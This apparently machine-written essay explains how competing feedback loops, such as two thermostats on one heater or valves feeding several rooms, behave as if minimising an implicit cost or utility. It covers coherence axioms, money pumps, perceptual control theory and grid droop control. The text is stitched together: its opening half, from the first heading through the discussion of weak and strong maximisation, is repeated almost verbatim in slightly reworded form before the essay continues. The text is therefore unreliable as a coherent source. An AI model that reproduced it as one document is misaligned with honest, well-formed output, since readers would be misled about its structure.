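# Competing setpoints and loop gains as an implicit utility function

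## Setpoints, gains and three meanings of a hidden utility

A feedback loop holds a quantity near a chosen value by measuring it and counteracting any departure. Thermostats, cruise controls and the reflexes that steady a limb all work this way. Many systems contain several loops that act through the same machinery but aim at different values, and such systems often settle at a compromise. An engineer may have chosen each value without choosing the compromise.

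Economists and decision theorists usually describe compromises with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number so that the agent chooses the available outcome with the highest one. How far this description fits a bundle of feedback loops is an open question. The bundle has an implicit utility if it acts as if it were maximising a single scalar function, though no part of it computes that function. Whether it has one depends on how the loops combine, and some combinations can produce choices that no ordinary utility function represents, such as circular preferences.

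### One loop and its parts

A control loop has a sensor, which measures a variable, and a setpoint, which is the target value for that variable. The error is the setpoint minus the measured value. The gain is the corrective output per unit of error. The output acts through an actuator, such as a heater, a muscle or a valve.

Marken, in *The Study of Living Control Systems*, reduces all this to two equations. In the first, the controller's output equals its gain times the error. In the second, the sensed value equals the effect of that output plus the effect of any outside disturbance. Both hold at the same moment, since the output changes the sensed value while the sensed value changes the output, so one has to solve them together. Write r for the setpoint, d for the value the variable would take with the loop switched off, and G for the loop gain, the total amplification once round the loop.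 The variable settles at

(G × r + d) / (1 + G).

This is a weighted average of the setpoint and the undisturbed value, and a large G brings it close to the setpoint. For example, a thermostat might have a setpoint of 18 degrees and add 2 units of heat per degree of error. If it is 8 degrees outdoors and the room loses 0.1 units of heat for each degree it is warmer than that, the loop gain is 2 divided by 0.1, or 20, and the room settles at about 17.5 degrees. With ten times the gain, it settles at 17.95. However, gain cannot rise without limit. Marken notes that a loop with a higher gain must respond more slowly to work properly.

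### Two loops on one heater

Now connect two thermostats to the same unit. One has a setpoint of 18 and a gain of 2, the other a setpoint of 24 and a gain of 1. Assume for the moment that the walls lose no heat and that the unit can cool as well as heat. The unit acts on the sum of the two demands, which with the room at T degrees is

2 × (18 − T) + 1 × (24 − T) = 3 × (20 − T).

The sum is zero only at 20 degrees. Neither loop has reached its setpoint there, but the first loop's 4 units of cooling cancel the second's 4 units of heating. The resting point is nearer 18 because that loop has twice the gain. Gains of 20 and 10 would also give 20 degrees. Larger gains hold the room closer to that temperature against a leak. In the leaky room of the earlier example, the pair settles at 19.6 degrees with gains of 2 and 1, and at 19.96 with gains of 20 and 10.

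Arbitration is the rule that turns the demands of several loops into one action, and adding the demands is only one form of it. Suppose that each loop has its own heater and no way to cool the room. *The Mind in the Wheel*, Slime Mold Time Mold's blog series on control systems and psychology, explains that a thermostat with only a heater can do nothing about a room above its setpoint. Above 18 degrees the first loop contributes nothing, so the second heats the room to 24. The room no longer settles at a compromise temperature, even though the setpoints and gains are the same as before.

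*Powers of Perceptual Control* (Taylor, 2023) describes the general case, which the sociologist Kent McClelland demonstrated in 1993. Two controllers with different setpoints act on one variable. When an experimenter pushes on that variable from outside, it behaves as though a single "virtual" controller were holding it. The virtual controller's gain is the sum of the two gains, and its setpoint lies between the two real ones, at a point determined by their gains. For the heater, the virtual controller is a thermostat with a gain of 3 and a setpoint of 20.

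McClelland's result is limited because the controllers integrated their errors, meaning that a persistent error produced an ever larger output. Engineers often add integration to remove the small shortfall seen in the leaky room. But at 20 degrees neither thermostat has an error of zero, so with integration one output keeps rising and the other keeps falling. The virtual controller lasts only until one controller reaches its maximum output. After that, Taylor writes, the other controls the variable as though the weaker one were absent. The room would leave 20 for 18 or 24 degrees, depending on which loop had more output in reserve.

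Integration causes trouble even when the setpoints agree. The engineering textbook *PID Controllers, 2nd Edition* simulates two motors that drive the same shaft, each with an identical integrating controller. A brief measurement error in the second controller leaves the first motor carrying much more of the load, while the second acts as a brake. The split never corrects itself, because both controllers respond identically to the shared speed error. The division of effort is therefore path dependent, meaning that it depends on earlier disturbances as well as the present state. With purely proportional controllers, the ratio of the gains fixes the division. The textbook's remedy is to keep a single integrator and distribute its output to both motors.

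### Whether the pair "wants" 20 degrees

The pair of thermostats arguably wants 20 degrees. Marken takes a test of purpose from William James, who compared iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. A card between the filings and the magnet stops the filings, but if a wall separates the lovers, Romeo finds another way to reach Juliet. On this view, a system has a purpose if it varies its actions to reach the same end despite disturbances. The pair passes this test because the unit's output changes to bring the room back towards 20 degrees when someone opens a window or lights a fire.

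But many things pass this test, including a leaky wall. The wall loses 0.1 × (T − 8) units of heat, which is exactly what a cooling loop with a setpoint of 8 and a gain of 0.1 would remove. It even resists disturbances, since a warmer room leaks heat faster. The algebra is the same for the wall and a weak thermostat, but few people would say that a wall wants the room to be at 8 degrees.

The pair also differs from a single thermostat with a setpoint of 20 and a gain of 3 because it has two loops that can be altered separately. Disconnecting the second loop takes the room to 18, and raising the second setpoint from 24 to 30 takes it to 22. An observer who can only disturb the room will find one goal, while an engineer who can inspect the controller will find two, so whether 20 is the system's goal or a by-product of two other goals may depend partly on which observer one has in mind. It is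 more useful to ask which function the system is supposed to be maximising, and people have meant at least three different things by that.

### Three functions under one name

One candidate is a potential function. This is a function of the present state whose downhill slope equals the combined push of the loops at every point. For the heater it is

V(T) = (18 − T)² + ½ × (24 − T)²,

which rearranges to 1.5 × (T − 20)² + 12. The room temperature moves like a ball in a bowl whose lowest point is at 20, and the implicit utility is V with its sign reversed.

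| Room temperature | Demand of the 18-degree loop | Demand of the 24-degree loop | Sum | Potential V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 | +6 | +6 | 18 |
| 19 | −2 | +5 | +3 | 13.5 |
| 20 | −4 | +4 | 0 | 12 |
| 21 | −6 | +3 | −3 | 13.5 |
| 24 | −12 | 0 | −12 | 36 |

The value of 12 at the bottom measures how far the loops still disagree, and it doesn't affect behaviour. With a single variable, any push that varies smoothly with the state has a potential, because one can add up the push from each temperature to the next. With several variables, a potential exists only if the variables' effects on one another satisfy a symmetry condition.

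A cost over time is a penalty on errors and effort added up along a whole course of behaviour, so it depends on the route as well as the resting point. Suppose that one unit of heat warms the room by one degree per hour, and that the penalty is 9 × (T − 20)² plus the square of the unit's output, added up over all the hours. Starting from 18 degrees, the pair incurs a total of 12, the lowest any controller can achieve. A slower controller with a setpoint of 20 and a gain of 1 incurs 20. So does a faster one with a gain of 9, which reaches 20 degrees sooner but spends more effort. All three rest at 20 degrees, so a record of resting points would not distinguish them. The total also depends on whose effort is counted. If a separate heater and cooler each ran at 4 units against the other, the room temperature would be the same, but the total would grow forever if both their efforts were counted.

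The third candidate, and the one economists most often have in mind, is a ranking inferred from what an agent chooses from different sets of options. A thermostat never receives a list of options, but one can treat the temperatures the room is allowed to reach as the options and the temperature where it settles as the choice. If the room is confined to between 21 and 23 degrees, the pair settles at 21, and if it is confined to between 15 and 19, the pair settles at 19. Both choices fit a ranking of temperatures by closeness to 20.

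A function can exist in the first sense while the choices fail to reveal it in the third. Suppose something keeps the room out of the band between 19 and 21.5 degrees. A room that starts below the band stops at 19, and a room that starts above it stops at 21.5. The potential is lower at 19 (13.5 against 15.4), but the loops respond only to the slope at the current temperature and do not compare the two ends of the band. The "choice" therefore depends on where the room started.

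### What consistent choice requires

Coherence is a set of conditions on choice that make a utility function possible. The main ones are listed below, with temperatures as the options.

| Condition | In plain words | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. | Between 19 and 21 degrees, it prefers 19, prefers 21 or treats them as equal. |
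| Transitivity | Preferences do not run in a circle. | If it prefers 20 to 19 and 19 to 17, it prefers 20 to 17. |
| Independence of irrelevant options | A new option may win, but it does not change the ranking of the old ones. | If it picks 20 over 18, then making 24 available never leads it to pick 18. |
| The independence axiom, for gambles | Mixing the same extra outcome into two gambles, at the same odds, does not reverse their ranking. | If it prefers 20 to a coin toss between 18 and 24, it still does when each carries the same one-in-ten risk of 10. |

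*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, presents von Neumann and Morgenstern's classical result that an agent whose preferences over gambles satisfy conditions of this kind, and a technical one called continuity, ranks gambles as if by the expected value of some utility function. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, so replacing u with au + b, where a is positive, leaves the ranking unchanged. Choices among outcomes that involve no chance determine much less about the function. Any function that falls as the temperature moves away from 20, equally on both sides, ranks temperatures the same way, but two such functions may differ in how they rank a coin toss between two temperatures against a sure one.

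Completeness is the easiest of these to doubt, because an agent with two concerns may have no settled rate of exchange between them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models a person who must choose between options she cannot compare, and does so by drawing a weight at random from some range. An observer who assumes that she has one utility function would think she was making mistakes in maximising it. Noise alone therefore does not show whether an agent is an imperfect maximiser or has no single scale. This problem does not arise for the two thermostats, because their rate is fixed at two to one.

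An agent whose preferences violate transitivity is open to a money pump, a series of trades that it accepts one by one and that leaves it where it began but poorer. For example, an agent might pay a penny to move from 18 degrees to 20, another to move from 20 to 24, and a third to move from 24 to 18. After three trades it is back at 18 and has lost three pennies. A system that only moves downhill on a fixed potential cannot complete such a loop, because it would have to return to its starting state at a lower potential, and each state has only one potential.

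The argument needs a premise about what the agent values. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher, considers stipulating that the agent is indifferent between any two worlds in which its wealth is the same. Without such a premise, the agent might like going from 18 to 20 to 24 and back, in which case it has paid three pennies for something it enjoys and no one has exploited it.

### When the claim of a hidden utility has content

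Perceptual control theory, which William Powers founded and Marken's book explains, is a rival to utility as a general model of agents. It treats behaviour as the work of many loops, each of which keeps some perception near its setpoint. Supporters of loop models complain that utility makes a thermostat and a person look equally simple, because all the difficulty goes into the utility function, which the theory gives little help in finding. A loop model at least has few parts for the thermostat and very many for the person. Herbert Simon made a related argument in the 1950s, when he described an organism that meets several needs without a utility function. The usual reply is that anything built from loops can also be described as maximising some utility.

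The reply conflates two senses of "maximising". In the strong sense, an agent has a known function, works out what each available action would lead to and takes the action that scores highest. This is a claim about mechanism, and it helps predict what the agent will do in new circumstances. *Math for AI safety* considers it a serious drawback of the classical picture that exact maximisation over an exponentially large space of possible futures assumes unlimited computing power. In the weak sense, an observer labels whatever the agent does as the utility-maximising action, so every system maximises utility in this sense.

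A utility function can be constructed for any agent by assigning 1 to the history in which the agent does exactly what it did, and 0 to every other history. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* credits the researcher Rohin Shah with the point that any history of behaviour is therefore consistent with coherence, since the agent could have a utility function that ranks that history above all others. This applies to a stone on a hillside and to the agent in the money pump, whose function assigns 1 to going round the cycle and paying.

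In the online discussion *Nope. Humans do have utility functions*, one participant defends functions of this kind because they give a model that does whatever the agent does. Another replies that the only way to build the model is to put a copy of the agent inside it, see what the copy does and declare that act to have utility 1. The declaration adds nothing to what the copy already predicts. I think this reply settles the matter for the weak sense but leaves room for an implicit utility, which belongs between the weak and strong senses. The thermostats do not compute V, so they are not maximisers in the strong sense, but we can use V to make predictions that could turn out false.

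## Setpoints, gains and three meanings of a hidden utility

A feedback loop holds a quantity near a chosen value by measuring it and counteracting any departure. Thermostats, cruise controls and the reflexes that steady a limb all work this way. Many systems contain several loops that act through the same machinery but have different target values. Such a system often settles at a compromise that nobody necessarily chose, even if an engineer chose each target.

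Economists and decision theorists usually describe compromises with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number so that the agent chooses the available outcome with the highest one. A system of feedback loops has an implicit utility if the whole system acts as if it were maximising a single scalar function, though no part of it computes that function. Whether such a function exists depends on how the loops combine, and some combinations can produce choices that no ordinary utility function represents, such as circular preferences.

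### One loop and its parts

A loop has a sensor, which measures some variable, and a setpoint, which is the target value for that variable. The error is the setpoint minus the sensed value. The gain is how much corrective output the loop produces per unit of error. The output acts through an actuator, such as a heater, a muscle or a valve.

Marken, in *The Study of Living Control Systems*, reduces all this to two equations. In the first, the controller's output equals its gain times the error. In the second, the sensed value equals the effect of that output plus the effect of any outside disturbance. Both hold at the same moment, since the output changes the sensed value while the sensed value changes the output, so one has to solve them together. Write r for the setpoint, d for the value the variable would take with the loop switched off, and G for the loop gain, the total amplification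 once round the loop. The variable settles at

(G × r + d) / (1 + G).

This is a weighted average of r and d, and a large G brings it close to the setpoint. For example, suppose a thermostat has a setpoint of 18 degrees and adds 2 units of heat per degree of error, and the room loses 0.1 units for each degree it is warmer than the 8 degrees outdoors. The loop gain is 2 divided by 0.1, or 20, and the room settles at about 17.5 degrees. With ten times the gain, it settles at 17.95. However, gain cannot rise without limit. Marken notes that a loop with a higher gain must respond more slowly to work properly.

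### Two loops on one heater

Now connect two thermostats to the same unit. One has a setpoint of 18 and a gain of 2, the other a setpoint of 24 and a gain of 1. Assume for the moment that the walls lose no heat and that the unit can cool as well as heat. The unit acts on the sum of the two demands, which with the room at T degrees is

2 × (18 − T) + 1 × (24 − T) = 3 × (20 − T).

The sum is zero only at 20 degrees, where the first loop calls for 4 units of cooling and the second for 4 units of heating. Neither loop has reached its setpoint. The resting point is nearer 18 because the loop with that setpoint has twice the gain. Gains of 20 and 10 would give the same resting point but hold the room closer to it. In the leaky room of the earlier example, the pair settles at 19.6 degrees with gains of 2 and 1, and at 19.96 with gains of 20 and 10.

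Arbitration is the rule that turns the demands of several loops into one action, and adding the demands is only one form of it. Suppose that each loop has its own heater and neither heater can cool. *The Mind in the Wheel*, Slime Mold Time Mold's blog series on control systems and psychology, explains that a thermostat with only a heater can do nothing about a room above its setpoint. Above 18 degrees the first loop therefore contributes nothing, and the second heats the room to 24. The compromise disappears even though the setpoints and gains are unchanged.

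Taylor (2023), in *Powers of Perceptual Control*, describes the general case, which the sociologist Kent McClelland demonstrated in 1993. When two controllers with different setpoints act on one variable, an experimenter who pushes on that variable sees it behave as though a single "virtual" controller were holding it. The virtual controller's gain is the sum of the two real gains, and its setpoint lies between the two real setpoints, at a point determined by their gains. For the heater, the virtual controller is a thermostat with a gain of 3 and a setpoint of 20.

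McClelland's controllers also integrated their errors, so a persistent error produced an ever larger output, and this limits the result. Engineers often add integration to remove the small shortfall seen in the leaky room. But at 20 degrees neither thermostat has an error of zero, so with integration one output keeps rising and the other keeps falling. The virtual controller lasts only until one controller reaches its maximum output. After that, Taylor writes, the stronger one controls the variable as though the weaker were absent. The room would then move from 20 degrees to 18 or 24, depending on which loop had more output in reserve.

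Integration causes trouble even when the setpoints agree. The engineering textbook *PID Controllers, 2nd Edition* simulates two motors that drive the same shaft, each with an identical integrating controller. A brief measurement error in the second controller leaves the first motor carrying much more of the load, while the second acts as a brake. The split does not correct itself, because both controllers respond to the same speed error and their outputs change together. The division of effort is therefore path-dependent, meaning that it depends on earlier disturbances as well as the present state. With purely proportional controllers, the ratio of the gains determines the division. The textbook recommends using a single integrator and distributing its output to both motors.

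### Whether the pair "wants" 20 degrees

The pair of thermostats can arguably be said to want 20 degrees. Marken takes a test of purpose from William James, who compared iron filings moving to a magnet with Romeo moving to Juliet. A card between the filings and the magnet stops the filings, but Romeo finds a way around a wall. On this view, a system has a purpose if it varies its actions as needed to reach the same end despite disturbances. The pair passes this test because, when someone opens a window or lights a fire, the unit's output changes to bring the room back towards 20.

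But many things pass the test. A leaky wall loses 0.1 × (T − 8) units of heat, which is exactly what a loop with a setpoint of 8 and a gain of 0.1 would remove. The wall even resists disturbances, since a warmer room leaks heat faster. The algebra is the same for the wall and a weak thermostat, but few people would say that a wall wants the room to be at 8 degrees.

The pair also differs from a single thermostat with a setpoint of 20 and a gain of 3 in having two loops that can be altered separately. Disconnecting the second loop brings the room to 18, and raising the second setpoint from 24 to 30 brings it to 22. An observer who can only disturb the room will therefore find one goal, while one who can alter the loops will find two. Whether 20 is the system's goal or a by-product of two other goals may depend partly on which observer we have in mind. A more useful question is which function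 the system acts as if it were maximising, and people have meant at least three different things by this.

### Three functions under one name

One candidate is a potential function. This is a function of the present state whose downhill slope equals the combined push of the loops at every point. For the heater it is

V(T) = (18 − T)² + ½ × (24 − T)²,

which rearranges to 1.5 × (T − 20)² + 12. The room temperature moves like a ball in a bowl whose lowest point is at 20, and the implicit utility is V with its sign reversed.

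| Room temperature | Demand of the 18-degree loop | Demand of the 24-degree loop | Sum | Potential V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 | +6 | +6 | 18 |
| 19 | −2 | +5 | +3 | 13.5 |
| 20 | −4 | +4 | 0 | 12 |
| 21 | −6 | +3 | −3 | 13.5 |
| 24 | −12 | 0 | −12 | 36 |

The 12 left at the bottom measures how far the loops disagree and has no effect on behaviour. With a single variable, any push that varies smoothly with the state has a potential, because one can add up the push from each temperature to the next. But a potential exists for several variables only if their effects on one another satisfy a symmetry condition.

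A cost over time is a penalty on errors and effort added up along a whole course of behaviour, so it depends on the route as well as the resting point. Suppose that one unit of heat warms the room by one degree per hour, and that the penalty is 9 × (T − 20)² plus the square of the unit's output, added up over all the hours. Starting from 18 degrees, the pair has a total of 12, the lowest any controller can achieve. A controller with a setpoint of 20 and a gain of 1 has a total of 20 because it corrects the error slowly. One with the same setpoint and a gain of 9 also has a total of 20, because it reaches 20 degrees sooner but spends more effort. All three rest at 20 degrees, so a record of resting points would not distinguish them. The total also depends on whose effort is counted. If a separate heater and cooler each ran at 4 units against the other, their effects on the room would cancel,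 but a total that included both efforts would grow for ever.

The third meaning, and the one economists most often have in mind, is a ranking revealed by choices. They observe what an agent chooses from different sets of options and infer the ranking. A thermostat never receives a list of options, but one can treat the temperatures available to the room as the options and the temperature where it settles as the choice. If the room is confined to between 21 and 23 degrees, the pair settles at 21. If it is confined to between 15 and 19, the pair settles at 19. These choices fit a ranking of temperatures by closeness to 20.

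This way of reading choices can fail to reveal a consistent ordering even when a potential exists. Suppose something prevents the room from entering the band between 19 and 21.5 degrees. A room that starts below the band stops at 19, and a room that starts above it stops at 21.5. The potential is lower at 19 (13.5 against 15.4), but the loops respond only to the error at the current temperature and never compare the two sides. The "choice" from this menu therefore depends on where the room started.

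### What consistent choice requires

Coherence is a set of conditions on choice that make a utility function possible. The main ones are listed below, with temperatures as the options.

| Condition | In plain words | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. | Between 19 and 21 degrees, it prefers 19, prefers 21 or treats them as equal. |
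| Transitivity | Preferences do not run in a circle. | If it prefers 20 to 19 and 19 to 17, it prefers 20 to 17. |
| Independence of irrelevant options | A new option may win, but it does not change the ranking of the old ones. | If it picks 20 over 18, then making 24 available never leads it to pick 18. |
| The independence axiom, for gambles | Mixing the same extra outcome into two gambles, at the same odds, does not reverse their ranking. | If it prefers 20 to a coin toss between 18 and 24, it still does when each carries the same one-in-ten risk of 10 degrees. |

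*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, sets out the classical result of von Neumann and Morgenstern. An agent whose preferences over gambles satisfy conditions of this kind, plus a technical condition called continuity, ranks gambles as if by the expected value of some utility function. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, so replacing u with au + b, where a is positive, leaves the ranking unchanged. Choices among outcomes without risk determine much less about the function. Any function that falls as the temperature moves away from 20, equally on both sides, gives the same ranking of temperatures, but two such functions may rank a coin toss between two temperatures differently.

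Completeness is the easiest of these to doubt. An agent with two concerns may have no settled rate of exchange between them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models a person who must choose between options she cannot compare, and does so by drawing a weight at random. An observer who assumes that she has one utility function would think she makes mistakes in maximising it. We therefore cannot tell from noisy choices alone whether an agent is an imperfect maximiser or has no single scale. This problem does not arise for the two thermostats, because their rate of exchange stays at two to one.

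An agent whose preferences violate transitivity can be exploited by a money pump, a series of trades that it accepts one by one and that leaves it where it began but poorer. For example, an agent might pay a penny to move from 18 degrees to 20, another to move from 20 to 24, and a third to move from 24 to 18. After three trades it is back at 18 and three pennies poorer. A system that only moves downhill on a fixed potential cannot cycle like this, because every step lowers the potential and so it can never return to its starting value.

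The argument needs a premise about what the agent values. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers stipulating that the agent is indifferent between any two worlds in which its wealth is the same. Without such a premise, the agent might simply like going from 18 to 20 to 24 and back. It would then have paid three pennies for something it enjoys, and no one would have exploited it.

### When the claim of a hidden utility has content

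Perceptual control theory, which William Powers founded and Marken's book explains, is a rival to utility as a general model of agents. It treats behaviour as the work of many loops, each of which keeps some perception near its setpoint. Those who favour loops complain that utility makes a thermostat and a person look equally simple, because all the difficulty is in finding the utility function, and the theory gives little help with that. A model built from loops at least has few parts for the thermostat and very many for the person. Herbert Simon made a related argument in the 1950s, when he described an organism that meets several needs without a utility function. The usual reply is that one can also describe anything built from loops as maximising some utility.

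That reply confuses a strong sense of "maximising" with a weak one. In the strong sense, an agent has a known utility function, predicts the outcome of each available action and takes the one that scores highest. This is a claim about mechanism, and it helps predict what the agent will do in new circumstances. But according to *Math for AI safety*, a serious drawback of the classical picture is that exact maximisation over an exponentially large space of possible futures assumes unlimited computing power. In the weak sense, an observer calls whatever the agent does the utility-maximising action, so every system maximises utility in this sense.

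A utility function can assign 1 to the history in which the agent does exactly what it did, and 0 to every other history. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* concludes, crediting Rohin Shah, that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, since the agent could have a utility function that ranks that history above all others. This applies even to a stone on a hillside, and to the agent in the money pump, whose function would assign 1 to going round and paying.

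In the online discussion *Nope. Humans do have utility functions*, one participant defends such functions because they yield a model that does whatever the agent does. Another replies that the only way to build the model is to put a copy of the agent inside it, see what the copy does and declare that act to have utility 1. The declaration plays no part in producing the act. This is a good reply to the weak sense, but it does not rule out a sense between the weak and the strong, which is where an implicit utility belongs. The thermostats do not compute V, so they are not maximisers in the strong sense. Yet V can be used to predict that the room will not rest at 23 when 21 is within reach and that it will never cycle, and either prediction could turn out false.

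It can do so because it depends on temperature alone. If a utility may also depend on the date, or the whole history so far, any apparent violation can be explained as a new taste. Anyone claiming a hidden utility therefore has to state beforehand what the function may depend on, fit it to some of the behaviour and test it on the rest. Edmonds similarly argues in *The Possible Incommensurability of Utilities and the Learning of Goals* that inferring a utility from the choices it should explain is circular unless the result predicts choices in another context. He doubts that it generally does. Chess players weigh material, control of the centre and time on the clock, and the rate at which they trade these against each other shifts with the position and the opponent. Edmonds concludes that the trade-off is a result of making the decision, not the motive behind it. The thermostats avoid this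 objection only because their gains stay the same across contexts.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, turn the demand into a test by counting a group as one agent when treating it as rational and goal-directed predicts how it behaves, including how it responds to interventions. They also note that the idea easily becomes empty. If a utility function gives every outcome the same number, every act is optimal. Anything then counts as an agent, and calling it one makes no false predictions because it rules out no action.

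Their worked example simulates five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each citizen has a separate utility and votes on how much their own country pollutes. The researchers changed how much individual citizens gained from pollution, as a tax might, and tried to predict the new levels by treating each country as a single agent with its own utility. Under median voting, the average error was 0.142, against 1.248 for a baseline that assumed no change. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, in which voters report how much they value each outcome and pay for the effect of their report on others, the error was 0.062 against 1.254. When one randomly drawn citizen decided for everyone, the single-agent model did worse than the baseline, with an error of 5.077 against 4.645. The researchers offer the simulation as a proof of concept, and part of the last failure presumably comes from randomness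 that would hamper any predictor. Still, the citizens' preferences had the same form throughout, and the rule for combining them determined whether a country behaved like one agent.

The two thermostats would do well on such a test if the interventions were changes of setpoint, but they do badly on a stricter requirement in the same paper. Jørgensen and colleagues require a non-trivial agent to change its policy in at least some cases when the rules governing its surroundings change. They prove that, under certain conditions on how the coarse description relates to the fine one, no such agent emerges from parts whose own rules never vary. The thermostats' fixed setpoints and gains are rules of this kind. If the wires are crossed so that a call for heat produces cooling, the pair responds as before and drives the room away from 20 degrees, whereas an agent that chose its outputs to reach 20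 degrees would reverse them.

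## Fixed gains added together

Both thermostats in the heater example read the same temperature, but loops that share an actuator often sense different variables, and the actuator may move one much further than another. If the gains stay fixed and the actuator responds to the sum of the demands, the system still settles where some weighted penalty is lowest, but the weights generally differ from the gains.

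### Gain divided by effect

Suppose that one valve feeds radiators in two rooms, and that each room has its own thermostat. Measure temperatures from the outdoor temperature, and assume that the rooms respond at once. With the valve at position a, the first room is at g₁ × a degrees and the second at g₂ × a. The valve moves at a rate equal to the sum of the two demands:

rate of change of a = k₁ × (r₁ − g₁ × a) + k₂ × (r₂ − g₂ × a).

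It stops where the sum is zero, at a = (k₁r₁ + k₂r₂) / (k₁g₁ + k₂g₂). Compare this with a cost that penalises the squared error in each room:

J(a) = ½ × w₁ × (r₁ − g₁ × a)² + ½ × w₂ × (r₂ − g₂ × a)².

The downhill slope of J is w₁g₁ × (r₁ − g₁ × a) + w₂g₂ × (r₂ − g₂ × a). Each term has gained a factor of g, because moving the valve by one unit changes the error in that room by g degrees. The slope equals the valve's rate of movement if w × g = k for each room, so

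w = k / g.

The weight is the gain divided by the actuator's effect. In the heater example both effects were 1, so the gains could serve as weights.

Suppose both thermostats have a setpoint of 10 and a gain of 1, and the valve warms the second room twice as much as the first. The valve rests at 6.67, where the first room is 3.33 degrees too cold and the second is 3.33 degrees too warm. Then someone insulates the second room, which raises the valve's effect on it from 2 to 4.

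| | Before insulation | After insulation |
|---|---|---|
| Valve position at rest | 6.67 | 4 |
| First room | 6.67 | 4 |
| Second room | 13.33 | 16 |
| Implied weights | 1 and 0.5 | 1 and 0.25 |
| Valve position that weights of 1 and 0.5 predict | 6.67 | 3.33 |

The valve rests at 4, although nobody has touched the thermostats. An observer who had worked out the weights in the old house would expect it to rest at 3.33, because a system that minimised the old cost function would close the valve further now that it has more effect on the second room. The valve doesn't close that far because the second thermostat still sends the same demand per degree of error.

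One function, the square of the summed demand, is unaffected by the insulation. With these settings it is (20 − first room − second room)², and in both houses the valve rests where this is zero. But it gives the same score to two rooms at exactly 10 degrees as to one room at 0 and the other at 20, so it poorly describes what the thermostats are for. If the function must penalize each room's error separately, the penalties depend on the building.

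The loops would keep a fixed cost function if each multiplied its demand by the actuator's effect on its variable, because each variable's weight in that function would then equal its loop's original gain. *Multidimensional Control* (2003), a paper on perceptual control theory, simulates many loops wired this way. Each loop senses a weighted sum of the variables in a shared environment and acts on those variables through the same weights. In the two-room house, loops with gains of 1 and 0.5 and this extra factor would rest at 6.67 before the insulation and at 3.33 after it. But the second thermostat would have to detect that its room had been insulated in order to apply the right factor.

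The formula still gives weights when the result is absurd. If the valve is replaced with a heat pump that warms the first room by 1 degree per unit and cools the second by half a degree, the second thermostat makes its own room colder by calling for heat. The first thermostat stops this only when the pump reaches 40, with the first room at 40 degrees and the second at −20. The implied weights are 1 and −2, so the cost falls as the second room gets further from its setpoint. With one actuator, as with one temperature, some potential function always exists, so its existence is weak evidence that the system serves any recognisable goal. The claim that the system minimises a cost has more content if the same weights still work after the setpoints or the weather change. Here they do, as long as the pump's effects on the rooms stay the same.

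### Ceilings and dead zones

The costs so far are quadratic because each loop's effort is proportional to its error. This proportionality can fail in real loops, because actuators run out of power and engineers often make a loop ignore small errors. The cost that such a loop implies is the area under the graph of its effort against its error, from zero to the given error, divided by the actuator's effect as before.

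| Type of loop | Effort at an error of size e | Implied cost |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional, with gain k | k × e | ½ × k × e² |
| The same, with a ceiling M on effort | k × e until this reaches M, then M | ½ × k × e² at first, then M × e − M² / (2k) |
| The same, with a dead zone of z on each side | 0 up to z, then k × (e − z) | 0 up to z, then ½ × k × (e − z)² |

When a loop's effort has a ceiling, the penalty grows linearly with error once the loop reaches that ceiling. For example, a loop with a gain of 2 and a ceiling of 6 reaches full effort at an error of 3 degrees. Increasing the error from 10 degrees to 11 adds 6 to the penalty, the same as increasing it from 3 to 4. Without the ceiling, these steps would add 21 and 7.

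When two opposed loops both reach their limits, and the limits are equal, their demands cancel whatever the gains are. For example, the heater in the room without heat loss might have setpoints of 18 and 24 degrees, gains of 2 and 1, and a limit of 3 units on each demand. The first loop's demand is full cooling whenever the room is above 19.5 degrees, and the second's is full heating whenever it is below 21. Between those temperatures the demands cancel, so the temperature doesn't change. A room that starts at 15 degrees stops at 19.5, while one that starts at 30 stops at 21. Higher gains widen this range. With gains of 20 and 10, the room can rest anywhere between 18.15 and 23.7 degrees.

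Since the cost is flat across this range, a weak third influence can decide the outcome. If the walls leak heat as in the earlier examples, the original pair settles at 18.95 degrees, compared with 19.6 without the ceilings. A small difference between the ceilings can also decide it. If the walls are sealed again and the second loop can call for 4 units, the room settles at 21 degrees, where that loop's demand has fallen to 3, the first loop's maximum. The first loop's gain does not affect this result.

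With three loops, ceilings can make the room settle near the median of the setpoints instead of the mean. If the setpoints are 18, 24 and 25, the ceilings are equal and the gains are so high that each loop reaches its ceiling at a tiny error, the room rests close to 24, because the loops with the lowest and highest setpoints cancel. Raising the highest setpoint from 25 to 40 doesn't change the resting temperature. With proportional loops of equal gain, the room would rest at the mean of the setpoints, and the same change would raise its temperature from 22.3 to 27.3 degrees. So a power limit, which an engineer may think of as a hardware property, can determine how much influence an extreme setpoint has.

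A dead zone makes the cost flat near the setpoint. In power stations, for example, governors adjust the power of turbines to help keep the grid's frequency steady. *Dynamic Droop Approach for Storage-based Frequency Control* (2019) assumes in its simulations that governors do not respond to deviations of up to 36 millihertz, or 0.06% of the nominal frequency. If two thermostats with setpoints of 18 and 24 each do not respond to errors of up to 4 degrees, neither acts between 20 and 22, and the room can rest anywhere in that range. A record of resting temperatures would look much like the record from two loops at their ceilings, but the electricity bills might be very different. If each loop had its own machine, the loops with dead zones would use no power in this range, while the loops at their ceilings would run both machines at full power.

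### Generators that share a load

On an electricity grid, many actuators respond to one shared error. The frequency of the alternating current is the same everywhere once the grid has settled, and it falls when consumption exceeds generation. Under droop control, each generator supplies more power the further the frequency falls below its nominal value. A generator's gain is the extra power it supplies per unit of fall in frequency.

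For such loops, it is more useful to look for a penalty on effort than a penalty on error. *Reverse and Forward Engineering of Local Voltage Control in Distribution Networks* (Zhou, Farivar and colleagues, 2018) gives a general method for finding one and applies it to voltage. The penalty is the area under the curve that gives the error needed to produce each level of effort. A proportional loop with gain k needs an error of u / k to produce an effort of u, so the implied penalty is u² / (2k), which is smaller when the gain is higher.

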